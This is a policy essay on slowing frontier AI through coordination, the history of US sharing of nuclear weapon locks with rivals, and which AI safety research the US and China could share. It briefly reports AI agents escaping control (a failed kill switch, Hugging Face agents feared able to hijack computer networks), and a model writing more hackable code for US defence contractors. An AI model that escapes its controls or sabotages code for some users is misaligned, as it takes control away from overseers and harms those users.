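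The second pause was sensible whatever OpenAI's other motives, because a company that keeps training after its kill switch has failed risks a much worse accident. Sceptics can point out that OpenAI may also have wanted to free chips for paying users. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported for Android Authority that the company was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

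OpenAI did not need a competitor to join its 11-day pause in September, but it would need one to join a much longer pause. Chief executive Sam Altman had already told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and Siddiqui reported that agreement might be difficult.

### The dispute over slowing down

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In this kind of research, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate halt. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

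In September, Anthropic's chief executive said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation (Amodei, 2026). He also thought the Hugging Face agents showed how dangerous a more capable group could be. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

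He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of powerful ones. Now, he argued, researchers would know what to do with the time. His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
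3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

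Some critics question Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Limiting the speed of AI development does tend to protect the leading company. But self-interest does not explain the whole plan, because Amodei is now asking for a law, and an outsider with daily access to Anthropic's laboratories could embarrass the company.

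Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing the point, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If researchers cannot make AI safe in the time available, a moderate slowdown only postpones the problem. The Toda Peace Institute objects to Amodei's reliance on a coalition of democracies, because a biological weapon or a runaway AI system would threaten members and non-members alike.

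The Trump administration has resisted new limits at home and abroad. In February it rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

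Lim and Kok report a different objection from Beijing, which says it takes safety seriously but opposes measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls, and he wrote in September that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI.

Suppose China needs six months to reach the present American level. If both countries agree to work at half speed, China will need 12 months, so a limit that looks equal doubles the American lead in time. A ceiling on how capable models may become would instead let China catch up, because the United States would have to wait at the ceiling until China reached it. China therefore has good reason to prefer a ceiling and the United States a speed limit, and each could sincerely describe its choice as a safety measure.

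IFP suggests using the official US-China dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods. This would leave both countries better prepared if a serious accident later persuaded them to slow down, without committing either to do so now.

### How many months a leader can spend

Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. Some people go further and claim that the leader can slow down alone by using up some of its lead. Whether it can depends on the size of that lead. Brookings says Chinese models trail by "several months or more". In May, Anthropic described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on the intelligence of their models, although it thought democracies had a large lead in computing power. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, democracies are six months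 ahead, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*.

The table shows what would happen to leads of this size if the United States slowed down for three months and China did not.

| Situation | Lead before | American action | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps its own pace | 6 months | Works at half speed for 3 months | 4.5 months |
| China keeps its own pace | 6 months | Stops for 3 months | 3 months |
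| China loses a third of its progress because it has no new American models to copy | 6 months | Stops for 3 months | 4 months |
| The lead was smaller than Washington thought | 3 months | Stops for 3 months | None |

The third case is optimistic, because China could keep copying models already available. The last case is a real danger, since Bessent's estimate in April was three to six months. A government that accepted that range and wanted to keep a two-month reserve could safely stop for only one month.

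A leader can therefore use its lead for a few weeks of safety work, or perhaps a few months. But Amodei says the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and no recent estimate puts the American lead that high. If his proposed waits stopped progress completely, three waits of 60 days or two of 90 would add up to a six-month delay. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue without the new model's help. Still, a slowdown as long as he wants would require China to slow down too.

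OpenAI's pauses barely reduced the United States' lead, because Anthropic and Google could keep working and the national lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. But OpenAI risked falling behind those companies within weeks. It could therefore pause for less time than the country, which is why company leaders who want a longer slowdown keep asking for coordination or a law.

### When a safety measure alarms the rival

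By 1942, leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission to keep their work secret. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the absence of their papers in foreign journals that year and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, as David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Soviet spies had already sent similar warnings, so the letter was only one reason for the programme that followed.

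AI laboratories could send the same kind of signal by accident. Suppose an American company moves its training offline, restricts its researchers' travel and stops publishing to prevent theft. Chinese analysts might conclude that the company is close to a breakthrough. They might then urge their own laboratories to take more risks or, in the worst case described by Katzke and Futerman, recommend an attack on the company's data centres. Guarding weights would still be worthwhile despite these risks.

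*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and recommends more transparency to reduce the risk of an attack based on a mistake. A company could also follow Osgood's advice to announce each step in advance by saying what it was about to restrict and why, and could cite a known cause such as a recent theft or escape. When OpenAI publicly explained that it had taken frontier training offline after an accident, it gave Chinese analysts an ordinary reason for the change.

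An explanation alone is weak evidence, since a laboratory hiding a breakthrough would offer the same one. It is more convincing if the company keeps doing things that would be awkward for a laboratory with such a secret, such as publishing its test results and letting its senior researchers attend conferences where Chinese colleagues can question them. The company can then protect its model weights and training details while leaving most of its other work as visible as before.

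## Sharing nuclear safety technology with a rival

Some safety measures protect a country better if its rival adopts them too, so the side that develops one first has a reason to explain it to the other. Since the early 1960s, American officials have had to decide whether to share devices that prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions. They told the Soviet Union about a simple lock during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War, and worked with Russia on more advanced devices in the 1990s. They refused when Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with the lock.

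### How the lock works

Permissive action links, or PALs, are coded locks on nuclear weapons. The early ones were electromechanical switches that kept the arming circuit open until someone entered the right code, which the soldiers guarding the weapon did not have.

A thief who tried one four-digit code every five seconds could try all 10,000 in about 14 hours. Later versions therefore used longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, the thief's chance of success is 1 in 100,000. Designers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes one designer as saying that the lock should be very hard to bypass.

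The United States originally wanted the locks because of its allies. It had placed nuclear weapons at bases across NATO Europe, some on allied aircraft with very few American guards. A congressional subcommittee inspected the bases in late 1960 and recommended electronic locks, according to a hearing transcript published by the National Security Archive. The committee had asked the physicist Harold Agnew to look into the idea. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there was a plan to install the locks. Officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon, or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", in the words of another National Security Archive document. The crash programme to fit the locks in Europe appears in the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

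Americans had just as much reason to fear a Soviet officer acting without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons without coded locks, so only discipline kept a local commander from using them. Washington might also have mistaken a single unauthorised explosion for the start of a Soviet attack. Locks on Soviet weapons would have reduced both dangers.

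But a PAL cannot stop a launch that a country's leaders order by mistake, and it works only if the military uses it properly. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

### What Washington told Moscow

The clearest disclosure came in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech to an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* printed the speech the next year, where Soviet officials could read it.

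Accounts differ on what else the Soviets received. Some say the Americans shared basic designs, and others say they shared only the idea. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, writes that the United States shared "information" about PALs and that it passed on basic safety and security technologies between 1961 and 1963, which suggests more than one speech. Scientists from the two countries were already meeting privately, and some of the Americans may have gone further than McNaughton did in public.

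There is much better evidence that the Americans shared the idea of the lock than that they shared designs. A public speech could explain what the lock was for and roughly how it worked, but it could not include a circuit diagram. The missing details probably mattered little for a device this simple. Soviet engineers knew how to build a switch that needed a code, and the useful information was that the Americans thought it worth putting one in a nuclear weapon.

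It is harder to know whether the news changed anything in Moscow. The Soviet Union later fitted locks too. However, *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) describes how the crisis gave Soviet leaders their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons under tighter control, so they might well have installed locks without any help. But the United States gave up so little through the disclosure that even a small chance of influencing them made it worthwhile.

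### How help could backfire

A country may be tempted to take more risks with a safer arsenal. Suppose a country stores its warheads away from its missiles. Each year, the risk that someone sets one off without permission is 10 in 10,000, and the risk that the leaders order a launch by mistake is 1 in 10,000, for a total of 11 in 10,000. Locks cut the first risk to 1 in 10,000, so the total falls to 2 in 10,000.

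The country's leaders may then feel safe enough to put the warheads on missiles that can fire within minutes. They would have much less time to check a warning, so the danger of a mistaken order might rise from 1 to 20. If the danger of unauthorised use also rose from 1 to 2, the total would be 22, twice what it was before the locks. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rival's military plans matter as much as its locks.

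This worry was weak in the Soviet case, because Moscow had already spread nuclear weapons widely among its forces. It is stronger for China and Pakistan, which have traditionally stored most of their warheads separately from their missiles. But locks would still help a country that was going to put its weapons on alert anyway, as the Pentagon thinks China is preparing to do.

Giving help may also make the helper's own weapons less secure. A rival that understands the coded locks on American weapons, called permissive action links (PALs), could look for a way to bypass them on a captured weapon, or to make them fail so that the weapons would not work in a war. A good lock should stay secure even when a rival understands its design, since its strength should lie in the secret code. But PALs also rely on where they sit inside the weapon and on what happens when someone tampers with them, and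 no weapons designer would want to explain those details to an enemy.

The rival has reasons to be suspicious too. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. For that reason alone, a nuclear state will usually insist on building its own locks, though it may still want advice.

### Ding's argument about know-how

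Ding asks why the United States helped some nuclear states and refused others, even though an accident anywhere could endanger everyone. Earlier studies focused on the motives of the country giving help. Its leaders may fear that assisting an unpopular government would hurt them politically. They may also think that help would signal approval of nuclear weapons and encourage other countries to build them, or that the recipient would take more risks, as in the example above.

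Ding accepts that these motives matter but adds that the technology itself matters too. A government can share a simple device by explaining the idea, because competent engineers can work out the rest. For a complex device, the engineers also need tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Sharing it takes long conversations between weapons scientists, who have to help each other without giving away secrets. They can do that only if they have already built trust through robust technical cooperation.

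The more advanced American safety systems show why a written description is not enough. They put "strong links" and "weak links" between the power supply and the detonators. A strong link is a tough switch that stays open until it receives a particular signal, and a weak link is a component that fails permanently in a fire. The weapon is safe if the weak link always fails first.

Anyone can understand the principle from those three sentences, but an engineer who wants to build the system has to choose materials that fail in the right order, whether the fire is slow or fast and whichever side of the weapon it reaches first. Engineers learn much of this from years of tests. An experienced American could help a foreign colleague avoid many mistakes, but the American would need to know something about the layout of the foreign warhead and might reveal something about the American one. Scientists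 who have worked together for years have a better idea of which questions they can safely answer and when a colleague is trying to learn secrets.

Ding supports the argument with interviews, archives and four cases. The table sets his explanation beside the two older ones.

| Case | Technology | Ties between weapons scientists | What Washington did | How well the older explanations fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
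| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Few | Shared it | Political cost fits badly, since relations were terrible |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | New and narrow | Withheld it | Political cost fits well. Proliferation risk fits less well, since China had tested its first bomb in 1964 |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very few | Withheld it | Both fit well, since Pakistan had just tested its first bombs and was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
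| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Many | Shared it | Both fit fairly well, since relations were good and Russia already had a huge arsenal |

The Soviet case best supports Ding's argument. If political risk determined whether the United States helped, the Kennedy administration should have been the least likely to help, and the Clinton administration should have found it much easier to help China, a trading partner. The difference makes sense if the Soviets needed only an idea while the Chinese needed years of contact.

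Pakistan's case is less useful, because all three explanations predict that Washington would refuse. Russia and China in the 1990s make a better comparison, because the donor and the decade were the same and the technology was similar. Russian scientists had much closer ties with the American laboratories than Chinese scientists did, and they got much more help. But Russia was also far more popular in Washington, which helped to create those ties. Four cases cannot fully separate the effects of ties and popularity, but the history of the laboratories gives some idea of how the two worked together.

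### American and Russian laboratories after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons institutes ran short of money. Scientists went unpaid, and large stocks of weapons-grade material were poorly protected. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited the two main Russian weapons institutes in 1992. Los Alamos and the other American weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, then began working directly with the institutes.

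The scientists started with basic physics rather than weapons. In one project they used explosives to produce the strong pulses of power needed for fusion experiments. Hecker (2026) says in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific research is always the best place to start building trust. The scientists then moved on to protecting nuclear material, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Ding finds that the United States shared complex technologies during this period.

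Cooperation was easier because the Americans and Russians worked as equals. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so each side had plenty to learn from the other, and neither could easily dismiss the exchange as charity or theft. The Russians also badly needed help, and the Americans feared what might happen if they didn't get it.

The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* says the United States and Russia worked together on nuclear security for more than two decades. It credits both this cooperation and each country's own efforts with improving nuclear security. Most of the joint work ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Long contact between scientists had let the governments share difficult technology, but it was not enough to sustain the exchange once the governments had fallen out.

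### China asks for the lock

China's weapons scientists had begun looking for American contacts much earlier. In 1978 Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited Los Alamos with a scientific delegation. Few Americans knew that he had close ties to the Chinese bomb programme. The following January, Agnew, by then the laboratory's director, chatted at a Washington banquet with a Chinese guest he knew as K.C. Wang. According to Hecker, Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

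The conversation led to an invitation, and in 1982, after he had left Los Alamos, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples, which Los Alamos wanted for its work on measuring Chinese tests from a distance. His hosts asked him for help with permissive action links, the locks he had been involved with since 1960. He later said of nuclear states in general, "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this."

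Officials at the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was doubtful, because although the treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, its ban on other assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons, and it counts China as a state that has them. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle. Officials could have described the general idea, as McNaughton had, but 20 years later the Chinese had surely heard of it and presumably wanted more.

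Ding's theory can explain the refusal, since the two sides had only just met, but Hecker's account suggests that officials never considered how they might share the technology. By 1994 Los Alamos thought China might have received help with PALs from Russia instead.

### The laboratory programme of the 1990s

The Chinese continued to give Americans access to their nuclear sites. In June 1990 they let five Americans tour Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories, although they knew that three of the visitors worked on foreign intelligence. When Chinese weapons scientists came to the United States in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Energy Department refused.

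Hecker visited China twice that year and concluded that it might need help making its weapons safer. They appeared to lack "one-point safety", a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a weapon's chemical explosive goes off by accident at any single point. China also seemed not to have switched to explosives that are harder to set off by mistake. It relied on careful handling, which protects less well if a truck crashes or a terrorist gets in.

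The Chinese scientists said they were interested in making their weapons safer. Hecker proposed weapon safety to Washington as one of four subjects for cooperation, along with basic science, converting military research to civilian use, and protecting nuclear material. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. A committee from six government bodies then checked the scientists' plans, partly because many officials feared Chinese spying.

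Work began in 1995, and the programme held five major workshops in its first two years. The main joint project was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine alarms, access controls and record-keeping to protect nuclear material. The demonstration was useful, but it took place at a civilian institute, and the direct ties with weapons scientists weakened. The Americans hoped to move on to weapons safety later, once success in these areas had created more trust.

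Chinese openness also had limits. In October 1994, China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur while Hecker's group was touring the main weapons centre, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee soon extended its investigation to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents containing details of the W-88, one of the most advanced American warheads.

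The committee's classified report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

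A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also wanted the government to weigh the value of contacts between the laboratories before ending them. Scholars at Stanford went further and said that some of the Cox Report's facts were wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted.

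Hecker points out that nobody has proved that the secrets came from Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for much of the period, so he has an interest in defending it. But the Jeremiah panel supports his main point, that spying took place and the Cox Report exaggerated how much it had helped China. Neither finding shows that the joint programme was the source of the leak.

China broke off all contact with the American weapons laboratories. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, wrote to propose a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, asked for a second letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get agreement in Washington that the cooperation was legal, but he could not get anyone to sign a statement that it had been beneficial.

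Qian had personal reasons to insist. Many Chinese people believed the Cox Report, and the pioneers of the country's bomb found that even friends and relatives thought they had copied it. Hu Side, a former head of the weapons centre, told Hecker that the accusations had also hurt him and Qian.

This episode counts against a strong version of Ding's argument. By 2004 Hecker and Hu had known each other for a decade, wanted to work together and had a list of subjects. They lacked only one sentence, which no American official would risk signing. Political risk explains that refusal better than a lack of trust between scientists does. Politicians had also imposed the ban on contact that, as Ding could rightly reply, kept complex technology from moving.

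### Civilian work and the Beijing centre

Because the two countries could no longer work together on weapons, they turned to civilian sites. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped Chinese agencies improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and move thousands of radiation sources from other sites. Terrorists could have used such material in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives.

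At a summit in 2010, China promised to build a training centre for people who guard nuclear material. The United States and China agreed in January 2011 to build it together, and it opened in a Beijing suburb in 2016. According to Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), it trains staff from across the Asia-Pacific to test equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers. Thorpe thinks the two countries would find it extremely difficult to build anything similar today.

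Hecker had moved to Stanford University in 2005, where he could talk to Chinese weapons experts as an academic. Stanford held six workshops with them in Beijing between 2014 and 2019. According to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023), the workshops avoided the usual trouble over secrets. China could by then build almost any security system it wanted, so its experts had little need of American designs. The workshops dealt instead with what a system had to protect against and how well different combinations of equipment would work.

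In August 2016, for example, groups of young American and Chinese specialists played the role of terrorists and invented ways to steal radioactive material and attack a city in an imaginary country. At a later workshop, they added detail to some of these plots and tested different sets of radiation detectors against them. An American and a Chinese participant could argue about where to put a detector without revealing how their own countries' detectors worked.

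The last two workshops were about North Korea, which worried both sides. The programme stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic. Brandt and Hecker admit that its success is hard to measure, and much of their evidence is that Chinese colleagues kept coming and asked for more. Hecker thinks it helped persuade Chinese experts, many of whom had first seen nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, to take it seriously. That is plausible, but he and Brandt organised the programme, so their assessment is not independent.

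Competition between China and the United States has derailed official talks on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), but private experts are keeping some of the work going. On 28 and 29 July 2026, Chinese and American specialists met at the Beijing centre for a Track II dialogue organised by NTI together with a Chinese arms control association and the agency that runs the centre. They discussed small reactors, wartime attacks on nuclear plants, and the use of AI to detect intruders and track nuclear material. Thorpe reports that the participants agreed people must stay involved in every AI-assisted decision at a nuclear facility.

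### What the break cost

American visitors to China in 1994 saw nuclear sites where security was lax or absent. Hecker, who has been back about 40 times, says civilian practice has changed dramatically. This fits the view of Pan, a historian of the civilian exchanges, that steady scientific diplomacy served both countries. Hecker believes that Chinese civilian experts shared much of what they had learned with the military sites, but he says the Americans cannot be sure because they lost their direct contacts.

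The United States also lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese weapons programme. The early visitors had met the people who ran it and seen laboratories hidden in the hills. Today the programme employs about 23,000 people and has modern facilities for studying warheads without testing them. American experts follow it mainly through published papers and other open sources. Early talks on how to verify a test ban and make warheads safer stopped before producing much.

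After the United States withdrew, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russian ones, as they had since at least 1993. In June 2020, when the Chinese weapons centre sent medical supplies to its Russian partners, its president wrote of their long cooperation and deep friendship. Hecker found that this work was mostly about science relevant to weapons, while the Americans had been trying to discuss guarding nuclear material and preventing accidents. The withdrawal left China with a partner that apparently cared less about safety.

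Hecker's account also gives his opponents a good argument. He says that Chinese scientists were much less interested in American weapons secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, checked computer models against experiments and linked military research to universities. China then rebuilt its own weapons centre along similar lines. It opened a graduate school there, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021, partly to preserve tacit knowledge as the scientists who had run nuclear tests retired.

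If he is right, friendly visits that revealed no secrets may have helped China build better weapons. Hecker answers that China would have succeeded anyway, and that Americans underestimate it when they attribute its progress to theft. Both can be true. China could also have learned most of what it learned about running a laboratory from the thousands of students it sent to American universities. Closing the laboratory programme therefore did little to protect that kind of knowledge, and it ended the discussions about safety.

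### Which lessons apply to other technologies

The PAL disclosure suggests that a government can share a safety device by publishing a one-paragraph description, if that is enough for a competent engineer in the rival country to build it. This requires no treaty, visits or trust. Officials should publish early, because a rival that has already built its systems without the device will find it expensive to add.

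When the help takes more than one paragraph to explain, the scientists need to know each other before it is urgent. American and Russian physicists began with fusion experiments and moved on to warhead safety within about three years. The American programme with China started with a narrower list of topics, left out most of the basic science that the Chinese wanted, and ended before it reached weapons safety. If a government waits for a serious accident before allowing contact, its experts will probably not know whom to call or what they may say.

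The Stanford method should also work elsewhere, provided the rival is good at engineering. For example, two countries that build driverless trains could compare what might go wrong in a tunnel without showing each other their software. The method is much less useful to a country that understands the danger but lacks the skill to build its own safeguards.

Safety methods for biology and AI are harder to share than those for nuclear weapons. A PAL, the lock on a nuclear weapon, does not make the weapon more powerful. In biology, the skills that keep a dangerous virus inside a laboratory are close to those needed to grow it, so a safety course can also train a weapons maker. Some methods for making AI safer have the same drawback. A PAL is also part of a physical object that only a government is likely to own, and removing the lock takes expertise. Software safeguards are often easier to remove,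 and a government that receives safety advice from abroad may not control the companies that write the software.

PALs also gave leaders in Washington and Moscow more power over their own officers, so the leaders had a selfish reason to install them. A device that limited the leaders themselves would be much harder to share, however simple it was.

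## Which AI safety work rivals could share

An American official could describe a lock on nuclear weapons in a speech without helping Soviet engineers build a better bomb. AI safety work varies more in how much sharing it would help a rival. A form for reporting accidents would give a rival almost nothing, but a method for making a model follow instructions may also make it a better product. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) tried to sort this work by how dangerous it would be to do with a rival.

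Researchers in the United States and China already collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American AI safety research has no foreign co-authors. Academics have official guidance to check a partner's identity and military links, but it gives them little help in deciding whether a particular piece of AI research is safe to share.

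### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which joint safety work could hurt a country that takes part:

1. It could advance AI everywhere, because work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable or easier to sell.
2. It could help the rival more than the country that shares.
3. It could expose secrets from outside AI. To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
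4. It could give the partner an opening for sabotage, such as a chance to hide a back door in shared software.

The effect of sharing a safety method depends on who already has it. Suppose a technique also cuts the cost of training by a tenth. If neither the United States nor China had it before, both move faster and the gap between them stays about the same. But if American laboratories were already using it, only China speeds up.

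The fear of sabotage has some recent support. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder made an application 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. This does not prove intent, since a model could pick up such a pattern from its training data. But an American official who read the report would scrutinise any safety tool from a Chinese company.

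### Ratings for four kinds of work

The study rates each kind of work against each risk.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
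| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification research** is well suited to sharing because it aims to confirm claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, which teaches a rival little about building models. The researchers may still have to discuss how each country's chips work, and one side could plant a weakness in the tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint development also gives each government more reason to trust the tools, because its own engineers helped build them.

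**Shared protocols** are written procedures, such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. The study rates them best suited to sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that a government will push for standards that favor its own companies. The study gives a Chinese example from telecommunications but calls such misuse the exception.

**Infrastructure** means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Chips lent for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, though a partner using the same machines would have a better chance of noticing. The category is broad, and Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Safety Institute, poses far less risk than a shared computing cluster.

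**Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. To find a model's upper limit, testers look for ways to improve its performance, and the same methods improve the product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge also contain expert information that governments guard.

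These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate probabilities or count past leaks. They also left the benefits of each kind of work for others to study, so the ratings alone are not enough to decide which work is worth sharing. The 22 co-authors work at institutions in Europe and North America, so the table does not show how Chinese experts would rate the same work. Some co-authors also have a stake in cooperation. Siddiqui is at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues that Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, helped found.

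### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Work that is safe to share still needs a partner who also cares about the problem. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, 16 of them from companies. They read each document in its original language, picked out 430 passages and labelled each passage by the risk or type of rule it discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

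| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licences or registration, watermarks, model tests, simulated attacks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on inputs, liability, trial schemes |

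Despite the agreement on dangerous abilities, American and Chinese approaches to biological and chemical weapons have differed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese government institute, also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Beijing has since given weapons misuse more attention in its national framework, so the gap has probably narrowed.

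The two countries differed more on persuasion, which American developers listed as a dangerous ability but Chinese documents rarely described as one. Chinese documents showed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much less than American documents did. Both sides worried about the theft of model weights.

The American side of the comparison is out of date, because it relies heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump has rescinded. The comparison also draws on what officials and companies wrote for domestic audiences, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that talks do not always do the most good on subjects where the two sides already agree. Agreement is firmest on subjects like reliability, which matter to anyone who sells software. Siddiqui and colleagues would leave those subjects to standards bodies and have officials discuss tests for AI abilities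 that threaten national security. Bucknall and colleagues consider those tests sensitive, so officials would have to discuss what to test for without sharing the tests themselves.

### Safety methods that also improve the product

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a RAND commentary from January 2025, recommends a shorter list that favours talks on risk management and incident reporting. It advises against most technical cooperation because safety work can also make AI systems more capable, an effect known as capability spillover.

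The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Developers use the method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them much better at following ordinary instructions. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method can also train a model to follow any set of values, including the Chinese Communist Party's.

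RAND gives two less direct examples. First, a good hacking test with automatic marking provides most of what developers need to train a model to hack. The model attempts a task, the marker scores the result, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This kind of training has become more important since 2025, so the study's "minimal to moderate" rating for evaluations may now be too low for tests that cover hacking. Second, research into how models work internally is meant to help people check them, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

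RAND also fears that sharing safety work could lead Chinese commanders to trust their AI too much. They might then put a somewhat safer but still unreliable system in charge of something important. American officials used the same reasoning to withhold nuclear locks from Pakistan.

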